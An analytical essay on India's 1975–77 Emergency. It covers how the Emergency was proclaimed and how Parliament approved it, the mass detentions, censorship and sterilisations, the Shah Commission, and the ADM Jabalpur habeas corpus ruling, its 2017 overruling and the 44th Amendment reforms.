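The Cabinet met at 6 a.m. on 26 June and approved a proclamation that was already in force. According to Goyal's *When the Cabinet approved Emergency—after it had been proclaimed*, the law minister, the cabinet secretary and the director of the Intelligence Bureau learned of it only that day. Article 352 did not require a Cabinet decision. The government's rules of business did, but Rule 12 let the prime minister depart from them, so Gandhi could waive her colleagues' only procedural protection herself. The journalist Inder Jit used the Shah Commission's interim report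 to argue that she could easily have called a Cabinet meeting on the night of the proclamation.

In Delhi, officials spent the night preparing arrests. According to an extract in Scroll from a book by the journalist Coomi Kapoor, the district magistrate, Sushil Kumar, wanted to use ordinary criminal procedure because there was no time to prepare detention cases against prominent politicians. His superiors insisted on MISA, which allowed preventive detention and would keep the courts out. Kumar's staff needed about 500 warrant slips for around 100 people and ran them off on duplicating machines that kept breaking down. Slips reached Kumar's house at about 4 a.m., but the full 500 were not ready, so the police arrested people first and officials filled in the forms afterwards. One of those officials recalled learning only at about 8 a.m. that an emergency was in force.

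Kapoor writes that Gandhi's staff had been working on the list of names since 12 June, the day of the Allahabad judgment. Delhi's lieutenant governor later testified that Gandhi had approved every name. The list included Chandra Shekhar and Ram Dhan, two critics from her own party.

On 27 June the president suspended the right to go to court to enforce the constitutional guarantees of equality before the law, life and personal liberty, and protection for people in detention. By 29 June the government had also changed MISA so that it no longer had to tell the new detainees why it was holding them.

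On 11 July, sixteen days after the president signed the proclamation, the Intelligence Bureau sent the Home Ministry its formal case for an emergency, a 34-page report on the threat of internal disturbance. Goyal treats the report as a justification after the event. The danger may still have been real, since Gandhi had seen intelligence reports on the protests before she acted.

### The case for and against in Parliament

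Both Houses began debating the Emergency on 21 July. The government mainly argued that its opponents had stopped behaving as a democratic opposition. Reddy asked the Rajya Sabha whether any opposition leader in England had urged people not to pay taxes, set up rival courts, sent students into the streets to throw stones, or asked the police and army to revolt (Rajya Sabha, *Statutory Resolution Seeking Approval of the Proclamation of Emergency*, 1975).

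The charge about the police and army was the most serious. When a speaker quoted Narayan's appeal, the opposition member Mahavir Tyagi told him to underline the words "illegal orders". Tyagi had a point, because refusing unlawful orders is different from mutiny. But Narayan had left each constable or soldier to decide which orders were lawful, and Reddy could fairly reply that no state government would want its police to work that way.

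Bhupesh Gupta belonged to the Communist Party of India, which was outside the government but supported the Emergency. He went further than the ministers and alleged a plot by right-wing parties, big business and the CIA. As evidence he cited swords and daggers found in the offices of the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation, and he called the arrests a pre-emptive strike. But he disliked parts of the censorship, and on the second day he complained that he could not publish the names of the American officials he accused.

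V. B. Raju, a Congress member, offered a more modest defence. He told the Rajya Sabha that the government had acted legally and that the constitution's framers had foreseen such situations. He was willing to let history judge whether the results justified the decision. He also said that "our leadership took the decision" and that many Congress members had not known what was coming.

Krishan Kant, another Congress member, made the most detailed case against the Emergency. He argued that the arrests under MISA proved the government already had the powers to deal with any conspiracy. If only a handful of people were responsible, as ministers said, he saw no reason for the whole nation to lose its freedoms. He thought a week of civil disobedience in Delhi would have achieved no more than the earlier protests in Bihar and Gujarat. He also noted that Gandhi had announced her 20-point economic programme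 only after the declaration, to justify it. The government, he added, had suspended personal freedoms but not the right to property.

Reddy answered that 1974 had been a more violent year than those before it, and said "Hence this Emergency". He had the figures with him but did not read them out because it was late. Even if he was right, violence in 1974 does little to explain why the country needed an emergency in the last week of June 1975.

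In the Lok Sabha, the agriculture minister, Jagjivan Ram, replied for the government after more than 14 hours of debate. He acknowledged that it had used the powers against political leaders. He said it was "better to take recourse to detention than to prosecution", because their propaganda would continue during a prosecution. The reason he gave for detaining them was therefore to keep them from being heard, rather than to prevent violence.

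### The votes

The Rajya Sabha approved the proclamation on 22 July by 136 votes to 33. The Lok Sabha approved it on 23 July by 336 to 59, according to its own record, *Statutory Resolution re: Approval of Proclamation of Emergency* (1975).

Many members were in jail and could not vote. Kant spoke of colleagues missing from the benches, and the opposition protested in both Houses that the government had imprisoned "leading members of Parliament", but neither gave a number. In the Lok Sabha, at least, the absences did not decide the result. The House had roughly 520 members, so the government would have won by about 150 votes even if everyone who did not vote had opposed it. The government won 85% of the votes cast there and 80% in the Rajya Sabha, so requiring two-thirds of those voting would not have stopped it.

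The arrests probably mattered more for their effect on the remaining members. Congress members had to decide whether to defy a leader who had just imprisoned two of their colleagues. Mohan Dharia, a Congress dissident, voted against the proclamation in the Lok Sabha, but the great majority of the party stayed loyal.

The government also limited what Parliament could do and what the public could learn about it. It asked both Houses to suspend questions and all private members' business. On 20 July the chief censor told the press it could name opposition speakers but not report their speeches. State radio then covered the ministers' speeches fairly fully but only named the other participants.

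After the vote in each House, most of the opposition read out a statement protesting that Parliament could not act as a free and democratic body, then walked out for the rest of the session. The Lok Sabha next took up a bill to stop the courts from questioning the proclamation it had just approved.

### Changing the constitution

That bill became the 38th Amendment, and two later amendments removed further checks on the government. The table gives the Press Information Bureau's summary of their main effects. The provision on separate proclamations comes from an editorial note on the legal site Indian Kanoon, and the December date comes from Tax Management India.

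| Amendment | What it changed | Check it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 38th (1975) | Barred courts from questioning the president's decision to declare an emergency; allowed separate proclamations on different grounds | Judicial review of the declaration |
| 39th (1975) | Put the elections of the prime minister and the Speaker of the Lok Sabha beyond the courts | Judicial review of Gandhi's own election |
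| 42nd (December 1976) | Barred judicial review of constitutional amendments; cut the powers of the Supreme Court and high courts; lengthened the term of the Lok Sabha and state assemblies from five to six years | Judicial review in general; elections |

The provision on separate proclamations suited the government, which had declared a second emergency while the first was still in force. The 39th Amendment served Gandhi more personally, as it was meant to take the Allahabad case away from the judges who were about to hear her appeal. Opponents soon challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court.

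A constitutional amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting in each House and a majority of that House's total membership. Congress and its allies had shown in July that they could reach both thresholds. The government could therefore change the rules lawfully, even though the framers had deliberately made amendment difficult.

Parliament had already postponed the general election when the 42nd Amendment came into force. Voters had elected the Lok Sabha in March 1971, so its five-year term was due to end in March 1976, but the constitution let Parliament extend the term by up to a year at a time during an emergency. This rule can make sense in a war, when voting may be impossible, but in 1976 it meant that a government could declare an emergency and then use it to stay in office.

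The fourth test of abuse is whether an executive disables the checks that could end the emergency or remove the executive from office. On this test, these changes are the clearest evidence against Gandhi's government. Public disorder might conceivably have justified some of the arrests, but it had no bearing on whether judges could rule on the prime minister's conduct in the 1971 election.

### How the government used its powers

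The government detained 34,630 people under MISA between 25 June 1975 and 19 March 1977. Charan Singh, the next government's home minister, gave Parliament this figure in April 1977 (Lok Sabha, *Written Answers*, 1977). The Shah Commission later put the total at nearly 35,000.

In 28,386 of these cases, or 82%, officials had made a declaration under section 16A, which the government added after the proclamation. The section let officials withhold the reasons for a detention from the detainee if they declared the detention necessary for dealing with the emergency. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not obtain habeas corpus, so most of them had no way to learn why they were in prison or to challenge it.

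Detentions under MISA varied widely between states. Maharashtra detained 5,475 people, Bihar 2,083 and Himachal Pradesh 34, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1978). Some detainees died in custody or on parole. These figures exclude people arrested under a separate set of emergency regulations, the Defence and Internal Security of India Rules, so the total number of arrests was higher. Charan Singh's ministry was still collecting figures for arrests under those rules in April 1977.

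Newspapers had to submit news about a wide range of government actions to a censor before printing it. During the first days, the electricity to newspaper offices in Delhi was cut off. The government later merged the four main news agencies into one and abolished the Press Council. In February 1976 a new Act restricted any writing likely to bring the government "into hatred or contempt" and so cause disorder. Officials sorted newspapers into "friendly", "neutral" and "hostile". They also censored reports of Parliament and court judgments, which further weakened the remaining checks because few people could find out when a judge had ruled against the government or a member of Parliament had criticised it.

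The sterilisation campaign had the least to do with internal disturbance. The Press Information Bureau gives 2.64 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.13 million in 1976–77. The total of more than 10.7 million exceeded the target of 6.74 million, according to the Deccan Herald's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* (2025). Several states denied rations, housing, jobs, loans or health care to people with more than two or three children who refused the operation. The Shah Commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the procedures and 548 complaints involving unmarried people.

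These totals include people who agreed freely, and nobody knows how many did. India had a family planning programme before the Emergency, but the number of operations tripled in one year, when the press could not report complaints and people had good reason to fear the police.

The prime minister's son Sanjay Gandhi, who held no public office, drove the campaign. He also ordered the demolition of thousands of homes and businesses in Delhi, according to *Judgment on Emergency*, a 1978 newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive. The authorities forced 25,962 public employees into early retirement. Whereas de Gaulle had kept his measures close to the revolt that prompted them, Indira Gandhi's government used the Emergency's freedom from scrutiny to pursue unrelated policies, which meets the second test of abuse.

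### The Shah Commission

The Janata Party, an alliance of opposition groups, took office in March 1977. In May it appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice of India, to investigate abuses during the Emergency and in the days just before it. He had received more than 48,000 complaints by the time his public hearings began in September. He submitted three reports, totalling 543 pages, in March, April and August 1978, according to South First's *Fifty years of Emergency*.

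Shah found that Gandhi had decided on the Emergency alone, without consulting her Cabinet, and that nothing justified it. He concluded that she had acted in "a desperate endeavour to save herself" from the consequences of the Allahabad judgment.

Congress members attacked the inquiry as soon as the government presented the first two reports to Parliament. In the Rajya Sabha's *Papers Laid on the Table* (1978), Shrikant Verma argued that the government had appointed Shah to examine excesses, and that Shah had exceeded his terms by judging the declaration itself, which both Houses had ratified. Others called the inquiry politically motivated. L. K. Advani, a Janata minister whom Gandhi's government had jailed, answered that a commission could only establish culpability and that convictions were for the courts.

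Verma's objection has some merit, but the commission's terms covered abuses of authority in the days before the proclamation, and the way Gandhi obtained it falls within that period. His point about ratification is weaker because Parliament voted after the arrests, under censorship and before any inquiry had taken evidence. Its approval could hardly settle whether the facts had justified an emergency.

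Another objection, from Mukherjee, was that the commission seemed to collect material only to support a conclusion it had already reached. He was an interested party, since Shah had ordered that he and Gandhi be prosecuted for refusing to take the oath or answer questions. But Justice Chawla of the Delhi High Court later ruled in their favour.

By law, anyone whose reputation was at stake in an inquiry had the right to cross-examine witnesses. Shah at first only "invited" Gandhi and Mukherjee to assist, which delayed that right. When he later served formal notices, he refused to let them cross-examine witnesses because they had not filed written statements. Chawla held that this breached mandatory rules and made the proceedings void for both of them, and he quashed the prosecutions. He did not rule on whether the Emergency was justified.

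The judgment weakens some of Shah's findings more than others. The findings about the timing of the Cabinet meeting and the home minister's letter, which was in the president's files, do not depend on cross-examination. The finding about Gandhi's motive is less secure because she never had a proper chance to test the evidence behind it.

Gandhi also seems to have considered drastic action before the Allahabad judgment. Open's *14 Days to the Darkest Phase of Indian Democracy* suggests that she might have imposed an emergency without it, since she had been talking of shock treatment for weeks. As early as January 1975, a newspaper linked to the opposition had reported a plan to arrest Narayan. If she was already considering an emergency, Shah may have given too much weight to the judgment. But this does not help the government's case either, because it implies that the rally of 25 June did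 not make the Emergency necessary. The simplest reading is probably that Gandhi had long wanted to suppress the protests, and that the threat to her position determined when she did it.

Some critics blame both sides. Outlook's *The Emergency* argues that Narayan and Gandhi both showed a lack of faith in the rule of law. The 1978 editorial agrees with Shah's central finding but says the opposition might have done better to wait for Gandhi's appeal before trying to force her out.

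The inquiry had few legal consequences. The Lok Sabha's *Motion re: Interim Reports of the Shah Commission of Inquiry* (1978) records the law minister's statement, during the August 1978 debate on the first two reports, that the police had registered cases but not yet filed charges. Parliament set up special courts in May 1979, but the Janata government fell two months later and Gandhi returned to power in January 1980. According to notes with the Internet Archive's copy of the Shah Commission report, no trials took place in those courts. The Press reported in *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt* (1980) that by March 1980 the courts had stopped operating and the Home Ministry had told booksellers to return all unsold copies of the reports. Some copies survived, and researchers can read the commission's papers through Archives of Contemporary India's *Shah Commission Papers*.

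### The election of 1977

In January 1977 Gandhi called a general election and began to release political prisoners, though Charan Singh's answer indicates that others were not released until the Emergency ended. Indians voted between 16 and 20 March with the proclamation still in force. Congress lost to Janata, and Gandhi lost her own seat to Raj Narain, who had brought the Allahabad case. The government revoked the proclamation on 21 March.

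Her reasons for calling the election remain disputed, but a common explanation is that she expected to win. Krishan Kant had warned in July 1975 that a government that stifles information to the people also blocks "the channel of information to yourself", and by 1977 the press had been censored for a year and a half. Her defeat is consistent with censorship having misled her, although leaders with a free press misjudge elections too.

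Another view is that she wanted to restore her democratic legitimacy. Her supporters had always insisted that the Emergency was constitutional. On its first morning, Mukherjee reassured colleagues in Calcutta by pointing out that a Rajya Sabha election was going ahead that day. A government that made this argument could not easily postpone elections forever. She may also have hoped to bring Sanjay's supporters into Parliament, since the Girilal Jain Archive editorial claims that nothing mattered more to her than making him her successor.

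These motives could have worked together, and the evidence does not clearly favour one of them. The law did not force her to hold the election when she did. While the Emergency lasted, Parliament could have extended its term by up to another year, and she had the votes for an extension.

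## Why did India's Supreme Court leave detainees without a remedy?

On 28 April 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to one, that people detained under MISA could not ask a court to release them while the Emergency lasted. The four judges accepted that officials still had to obey the law, but held that detainees had temporarily lost the right to challenge violations in court. The ruling overturned contrary decisions by several high courts.

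### Article 359 and the order of June 1975

Part III of India's constitution lists fundamental rights that people can normally ask the courts to enforce. Under Article 359, the president could suspend "the right to move any court" to enforce whichever of these rights he named, for as long as an emergency lasted. He could also halt cases already before the courts.

President Ahmed's order of 27 June 1975 named Article 14, on equality before the law, and Articles 21 and 22. Article 21 protects everyone from losing life or personal liberty "except according to procedure established by law". Article 22 gives people in preventive detention further protections, including the right to learn the grounds for their detention and respond to them. In January 1976 he added Article 19, on free speech, assembly and movement.

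Earlier orders had been narrower, and Indian courts had reviewed detentions closely during a previous emergency. In November 1962, during a war with China, the president suspended the enforcement of Articles 21 and 22 only for people held under a particular defence ordinance. In *Makhan Singh* (1964), the Supreme Court held that such detainees could still argue that officials had broken the law's mandatory provisions or acted in bad faith. In another case, it released the politician Ram Manohar Lohia because officials had detained him to protect "law and order", while the rule they relied on used the term "public order".

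The 1975 order did not mention any particular detention law. In *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur vs. S. S. Shukla* (1976), usually known as *ADM Jabalpur*, Chief Justice A. N. Ray concluded that the government had deliberately left out the earlier condition because it knew how the courts had interpreted it.

### What the high courts decided

Detainees petitioned the high courts for habeas corpus under Article 226, which allows those courts to enforce fundamental rights and to act "for any other purpose". The government replied that the president's order barred the petitions from the start. At least seven high courts disagreed: Allahabad, Bombay (at Nagpur), Delhi, Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh, Punjab and Haryana, and Rajasthan. Justice H. R. Khanna, who dissented in the Supreme Court, counted nine by adding Andhra Pradesh and Madras, but the official summary of the case lists those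 two, along with Kerala, as agreeing with the government.

The high courts said they could check whether the official who signed a detention order had the power to do so and had met the conditions in MISA. They did not claim a power to decide whether India needed an emergency. Some courts were also willing to hear claims that an official had acted in bad faith or for irrelevant reasons. Section 16A of MISA made this harder by letting officials keep their reasons secret, so the judges at Nagpur read in an exception that let the court see them.

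### The majority's argument

Ray's judgment in *ADM Jabalpur* can be set out in five steps:

1. Article 359 lets the president suspend the right to ask a court to enforce a fundamental right.
2. The order of June 1975 did this for Article 21, without any conditions.
3. Article 21 is the only source of the right to personal liberty against the state.
4. Anyone who seeks habeas corpus against the state, on whatever ground, is therefore trying to enforce Article 21.
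5. So no detainee can bring such a case while the order is in force.

Ray called the claim that Article 21 was the only source of the right to personal liberty "the heart of the matter". Before 1950, Indians could seek habeas corpus under section 491 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Ray held that this older right no longer existed separately once the constitution made personal liberty a fundamental right. Parliament had also repealed section 491, because Article 226 seemed to make it unnecessary. Ray argued that if the older right had survived, detainees could rely on it and suspending Article 21 would achieve nothing.

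Ray then addressed detainees' claims that officials had broken MISA itself. Article 21 allows the state to detain people only under a law, and Ray read this as covering both the power to detain and the procedure for using it. On this view, an official who broke MISA also breached Article 21, so the order barred the complaint.

Ray also held that courts could not decide claims of bad faith because Section 16A(9) kept the grounds for a detention secret, even from judges. He upheld the section as a valid rule of evidence. He thought the government's periodic reviews, which the detaining authorities themselves carried out at least every four months, gave detainees enough protection against misuse.

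One objection was that a president could not amend Article 226 by decree. Ray replied that the order left the courts' powers intact and took away only the individual's standing to bring a case. The distinction made no difference to detainees, who still could not bring a case.

The other three judges in the majority reached the same result for somewhat different reasons. Justice Y. V. Chandrachud thought that once the president had suspended enforcement of the right to liberty, a detainee could not enforce it by attributing it to another source. Justice P. N. Bhagwati agreed with Ray that Article 21 had absorbed the older principle, but accepted that people could still enforce specific rights that Parliament had given them by statute. Justice M. H. Beg held that a properly authenticated order by an authorised official was enough to defeat a petition.

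The majority left some small openings. Chandrachud would have let a court set aside an order that revealed an improper motive on its face, and Beg thought a court could free someone held by an officer with no authority to detain anyone. Beg also suggested that a detainee might sue for damages over a malicious detention. Bhagwati said that people could challenge unlawful acts once the Emergency ended, as under British martial law. But while the Emergency lasted, none of this would release someone held under an order that looked regular. In a later case, the Supreme Court described the orders of 1975 and 1976 as a "total or blanket ban" on enforcing the rights they named.

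### Khanna's dissent

Khanna accepted that the president's order was valid and that nobody could rely on Article 21 while it lasted, but he denied that Article 21 was the only source of the right to liberty.

He argued that the state had needed legal authority to imprison people long before India had a constitution. In 1772 the English judge Lord Mansfield freed James Sommersett, an enslaved man held on a ship in London, because no law authorised his captivity. In a 1931 appeal from Nigeria, Lord Atkin held that the executive could not interfere with a British subject's liberty without showing a court that this was lawful. Indian high courts had followed that ruling, and Article 372 of the constitution kept existing law in force. India's penal code also made it a crime to confine someone without legal authority.

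In Khanna's view, Article 21 added to this older principle by requiring any law that allowed imprisonment to also set out a procedure. He could not accept that the framers had made liberty easier to take away by giving it this extra protection.

Khanna then distinguished fundamental rights from rights under ordinary statutes. Article 359 allowed the president to suspend only the enforcement of fundamental rights. MISA specified who could order a detention and for what purposes, so an official who ignored those conditions broke the statute. A detainee could challenge that without invoking Article 21. He added that no provision of the constitution let anyone suspend the high courts' power to issue habeas corpus.

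Khanna also considered what would follow if the government were right. A head constable could arrest someone out of personal spite and hold them indefinitely, and no court could intervene. Since Article 21 protects life as well as liberty, courts would also be powerless over an unlawful killing. Officials would have "more or less despotic powers" and would not need a detention law to use them. He thought that if the order could be read another way, judges should prefer that reading, especially as India had supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which condemns arbitrary arrest.

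Ray did not think such examples helped. When lawyers for the detainees mentioned gas chambers, he replied that people with faith in their country would not "paint pictures of diabolic distortion". He was right that an extreme example does not prove that a power is absent. But Khanna used his examples to choose between two possible readings of the constitution, and what each reading would permit is relevant to that choice.

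Khanna's position was also more limited than its reputation might suggest. He accepted preventive detention and put the security of the state before the individual's interests. He said a court could not substitute its own judgment for an official's on whether a detention was necessary. He also declined to decide whether section 16A(9) was valid, because he thought the high courts should consider it first. If his view had prevailed, detainees would have got a hearing, but perhaps one in which the judge could not see the government's grounds for holding them.

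Even that kind of hearing could have helped some people, such as those the Delhi police arrested before the paperwork was ready. A judge would not have needed secret intelligence to check whether a valid order existed at the time of arrest.

### Where the majority's argument fails

The majority's reading of the order itself was well supported. Article 359 plainly allowed the president to suspend enforcement of Article 21, and he had done so without conditions.

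The claim that Article 21 was the only source of the right to liberty is much weaker. Ray's main argument for it was that the suspension would otherwise be pointless. But the suspension would still, for example, have prevented detainees from relying on Article 22 to demand the grounds for their detention, and let Parliament pass harsher detention laws without challenge under the suspended articles. The court had also accepted in *Makhan Singh* that after 1950 a detainee could seek habeas corpus under either the constitution or section 491. As Khanna pointed out, this suggests that putting a remedy in the constitution does not automatically abolish an older one.

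But the weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that every challenge to a detention is an attempt to enforce Article 21. Even if Ray was right that no general right to liberty existed outside that article, an official who detained someone for a purpose that MISA did not allow would still be breaking an Act of Parliament. He would also be breaching Article 21, but that does not show that the detainee must rely on it.

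Bhagwati, who was in the majority, accepted that a detainee could enforce section 8 of MISA, which required the authorities to communicate the grounds of detention, wherever that section still applied, because it created a statutory right. He did not extend this to the conditions for making a detention order, because he found no statute that gave people a general right not to lose their liberty except in accordance with law. This distinction is weak, since the conditions limit a power to imprison and mainly protect the people who might be imprisoned.

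Chandrachud's version is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on Article 21 being the only source of the right. It would be odd if the framers had let the president suspend the strongest form of a right but not a weaker one. But his version doesn't fit easily with Article 359's reference to rights "conferred by Part III". Khanna took those words at face value, while Chandrachud had to read them as identifying the kind of right involved, not as limiting what the president could suspend.

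*Makhan Singh* also supported Khanna. Ray set it aside because it had dealt with a conditional order, and Khanna agreed that remarks based on that order's wording no longer applied. But the judges in that case had also said that a complaint about a breach of the detention law's mandatory provisions fell outside Article 359(1) itself. A new order could not change the meaning of the article that authorised it. Ray treated the remark as unnecessary to the earlier decision and so not strictly binding, but he still needed a better reason to reject it.

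### The court's other emergency ruling

Less than six months before *ADM Jabalpur*, in *Indira Nehru Gandhi vs Shri Raj Narain & Anr* (1975), the Supreme Court had struck down part of a constitutional amendment that the government had passed to protect Indira Gandhi. Four of the five judges in *ADM Jabalpur* (Ray, Khanna, Beg and Chandrachud) had also sat in the earlier case.

The case was her appeal against the Allahabad judgment. The judge there had found that she used the services of Yashpal Kapur while he was still a government employee, and that officials had built platforms and supplied power for loudspeakers at her rallies. The Supreme Court was due to hear the appeal on 11 August 1975. *Fifty Years Of The Emergency* (Bhatt, 2025) reports that Parliament received the bill for the 39th Amendment on 7 August and the president approved it on 10 August. The amendment created Article 329A,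 whose fourth clause declared her election valid and the Allahabad judgment void. Parliament had separately changed the election law retroactively.

On 7 November the court struck down the fourth clause but upheld Gandhi's election. According to LegalFly's *Case Summary*, she won her appeal because of retrospective changes to the election law. She therefore kept her seat under an ordinary statute rather than the constitutional amendment.

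The judges struck down the clause using the "basic structure" doctrine, which the court had established in *Kesavananda Bharati* in April 1973 by seven votes to six. Under the doctrine, Parliament can amend any part of the constitution but cannot destroy its essential features. In a later ruling that followed *Raj Narain*, the court explained that the constitution gives Parliament a limited power of amendment, and Parliament cannot use that power to make it unlimited.

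The constitution does not list these essential features, so judges have to identify them case by case. Critics can fairly object that this lets unelected judges overrule a large elected majority on grounds that are not in the text. But in 1975 the government had enough votes to amend the constitution, so only a limit on what an amendment could do was likely to stop it.

Raj Narain's lawyers argued that the fourth clause destroyed judicial review and the separation of powers, because Parliament had cancelled a court's decision in a particular case. According to Tax Management India's copy of the judgment, they also argued that the amendment was invalid because the government had detained several members of Parliament without giving them reasons. The court did not base its ruling on the second argument.

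The basic structure doctrine was of little use to the detainees in 1976 because it protects the constitution from amendments. In *Raj Narain*, the government had tried to change the constitution, so the court could say that the change went too far. In *ADM Jabalpur*, the government relied on Article 359, which had been in the constitution since 1950 and which the doctrine could not easily limit. Beg even suggested that the emergency provisions could themselves be part of the basic structure.

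The November ruling in *Raj Narain* took away nothing Gandhi needed, because she had already won under the new election law, whereas a ruling for the detainees would have let thousands of people challenge their imprisonment. *Raj Narain* is therefore good evidence that the judges would reject some of the government's legal claims, but weaker evidence that they would stop it from doing something it badly wanted to do.

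### Text, deference or pressure?

The wording of Article 359 partly explains the 1976 ruling. The article gave the president a very broad power, and the government had drafted an order that used all of it. But the wording only allowed the majority's answer and did not require it, since at least seven high courts and one Supreme Court judge had read the same words and found room for some review.

Deference to the executive explains more of the ruling. Hindustan Times' *ADM Jabalpur* (2025) blames the ruling on this deference combined with legal formalism. Ray wrote that judges lack the information and the political responsibility needed to decide how far a crisis justifies controls on individuals. He relied on *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), in which Britain's highest court refused to examine the grounds for a wartime detention.

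There is a reasonable case for such deference on questions of security, because a judge who has not seen the relevant intelligence may wrongly release a dangerous person and cause serious harm. But the high courts had already left the government to decide whether an emergency was needed, and much of what they proposed to examine, such as whether an official had the power to sign an order, required no expertise in security. Ray also acknowledged that detainees in wartime Britain could still go to court, and that judges could hold an act illegal if the regulations did not authorise it. The British precedent therefore supported narrow review, not closing the courts to detainees.

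Some critics suspect that judges were afraid for their careers or grateful for their promotions. By convention, the Supreme Court's most senior judge became chief justice. In April 1973, immediately after *Kesavananda*, Gandhi's government passed over three senior judges, J. M. Shelat, K. S. Hegde and A. N. Grover, and appointed Ray. The three, who resigned, had ruled against the government in that case, while Ray had supported it. Every judge who heard *ADM Jabalpur* knew that the government was willing to break the convention.

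In January 1977 the government again passed over the judge next in line for chief justice. It appointed Beg instead of Khanna, and Khanna resigned. LegalFly's *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla (1976)* states that he lost the post because of his dissent. That is the most likely explanation, although he had also voted against the government in *Kesavananda*. Chandrachud and Bhagwati both became chief justice later, under other prime ministers.

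The 1977 appointment cannot have caused a ruling made nine months earlier. At most, it shows that a judge in 1976 would have been right to expect dissent to hurt his career. The 1973 appointment may have influenced the ruling by frightening the other judges, or simply by giving the court a chief justice who already took a broad view of the government's powers. Ray's vote in *Kesavananda* came before his promotion, which suggests the second explanation in his case.

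Other evidence suggests that the pressure had limits. In June 1975 Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer had to decide alone whether to suspend the Allahabad judgment. Bhatt recounts, from the judge's autobiography, that the law minister, who had earlier helped Krishna Iyer's career, asked to discuss the case with him privately. Krishna Iyer refused to meet him and gave Gandhi only a conditional stay. Ray, Beg and Chandrachud were just as exposed to pressure in November 1975, when the court struck down the clause protecting her election.

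The most likely explanation combines all three causes. The text gave the judges in the 1976 majority a legal argument for the government that an honest judge could have accepted. They were also strongly inclined to trust the government on security, and its control of promotions gave them another reason not to question its claims. No judge in the majority is known to have admitted voting out of fear or ambition, and nobody can say how much the government's control of promotions influenced any one of them.

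### The overruling in 2017

Khanna had described a dissent in a final court as an appeal to "the intelligence of a future day". The Supreme Court formally overruled *ADM Jabalpur* in August 2017, in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. In *Habeas Corpus Case and Its Culmination* (2018), Satya Poot Mehrotra, a former judge of the Allahabad High Court, treats the two cases as a single story ending with *Puttaswamy*.

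In *Puttaswamy*, nine judges had to decide whether privacy was a fundamental right even though the constitution does not mention it. This brought them back to the question that had divided Ray and Khanna, of whether people have only the rights that the constitution's text gives them.

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had been in the 1976 majority, wrote the leading opinion for himself and three colleagues. He held that all four majority judgments were seriously flawed. He reasoned that people have rights to life and personal liberty because they are human, and that the constitution recognises these rights but does not create them. People would have them, and some means of enforcing them, even under a democratic constitution that listed no rights. He therefore concluded that Khanna had been right: suspending Article 21 did not allow the state to imprison people without legal authority.

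This reasoning rejects the claim Ray had called the heart of the matter. It is also broader than the detainees needed in 1976. They could have won on Khanna's narrower ground that an official who detains people under an Act of Parliament has to follow that Act. A judge can accept that without deciding whether rights exist before constitutions.

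## What did India and France change afterwards, and have the changes been tested?

By June 1979 India had rewritten the emergency clause that Gandhi used. France amended Article 16 only in 2008, and changed much less. Neither country has declared an emergency under its amended clause, so nobody knows how most of the new rules would work in a crisis. But both governments have since used other emergency powers, and stricter clauses may push governments towards laws that are easier to use.

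### India's 44th Amendment

In May 1978 Shanti Bhushan, who had been Raj Narain's lawyer in the Allahabad case and was now the Janata government's law minister, proposed a constitutional amendment. In his statement of reasons, printed with *The Constitution (Forty-Fourth Amendment)* (1978), he warned that "a transient majority" could take away fundamental rights. The amendment restored the Lok Sabha's five-year term, deleted the article that had protected Gandhi's election and rewrote most of Article 352. Its emergency provisions took effect on 20 June 1979, according to the notes in Parliament of India's *Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment) Act, 1978* (1978).

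The table applies the new rules to the events of 1975–77.

| New rule | What happened in 1975–77 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is war, external aggression or armed rebellion, or imminent danger of one of them; "internal disturbance" no longer counts | Ministers cited protests, violence in 1974 and appeals to the police and army | Gandhi would have needed a different ground |
| The Cabinet must give the president its decision in writing before he signs | The Cabinet met about six hours after he signed | A delay of hours, and a chance for ministers to object |
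| Both Houses must approve within one month instead of two | They took 28 days | None |
| Approval needs a majority of each House's total membership and two-thirds of those voting | The votes were 336 to 59 and 136 to 33 | Probably none |
| The emergency lapses after six months unless both Houses renew it by the same majority | Each House voted once in 21 months | Up to three more votes |
| The Lok Sabha can end the emergency by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days | 59 members voted against; about 52 could have forced a sitting | A debate, but no revocation |
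| The president cannot suspend the enforcement of Articles 20 and 21 | He suspended the enforcement of Article 21 two days after the declaration | Detainees could have gone to court |
| The clause barring judicial review of the declaration is gone | Parliament added that clause after the declaration | Uncertain |

Bhushan reasoned that an emergency virtually amends the constitution while it lasts, so it should need the same majority as an amendment. But Gandhi's government had that majority and used it in 1975 to pass the 38th and 39th Amendments.

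The arrests of members could have changed the result only in the Rajya Sabha, where the government's opponents would have needed 36 more votes to deny it a two-thirds majority. The House had at most 250 members, so as many as 81 did not vote. Some of them were probably government supporters, so a government defeat without the arrests was possible but unlikely.

The new rule also leaves a government some reason to arrest its opponents before a vote. With opponents in jail, the government can more easily win two-thirds of those voting, and the amendment has no provision for detained members to vote. The arrests don't help it reach the other threshold, a majority of the total membership, because absent members still count toward the total.

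The six-month limit might have mattered more before June 1975 than after it. The emergency declared during the 1971 war was still in force, and Gandhi's home minister thought its powers were sufficient. Under the new rules, the government would have had to ask Parliament to renew that emergency about seven times by June 1975, each time explaining why a war of less than two weeks still required it. If Parliament had let it lapse, the state would have had a duty to respect free speech and assembly on the morning of 25 June 1975.

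Under the amendment, the Emergency would have come up for renewal in January 1976, July 1976 and January 1977. Congress could have won the first two votes easily. The third would have come due just after Gandhi called the election. Once the Lok Sabha is dissolved, the amendment lets the Rajya Sabha alone keep an emergency going until 30 days after the new Lok Sabha first sits.

Regular votes would still have made the government explain itself. In July 1975 Jagjivan Ram told the Lok Sabha that a return to normal would depend on the opposition parties' behaviour. With a six-month limit, the government would have had to show that the danger continued. The public might have heard little of the debate, though. The amendment protects newspapers from legal proceedings over substantially true reports of Parliament, unless someone proves malice. It does not expressly stop a censor from blocking a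 report before publication, although Bhushan described the protection as a right to report "freely and without censorship".

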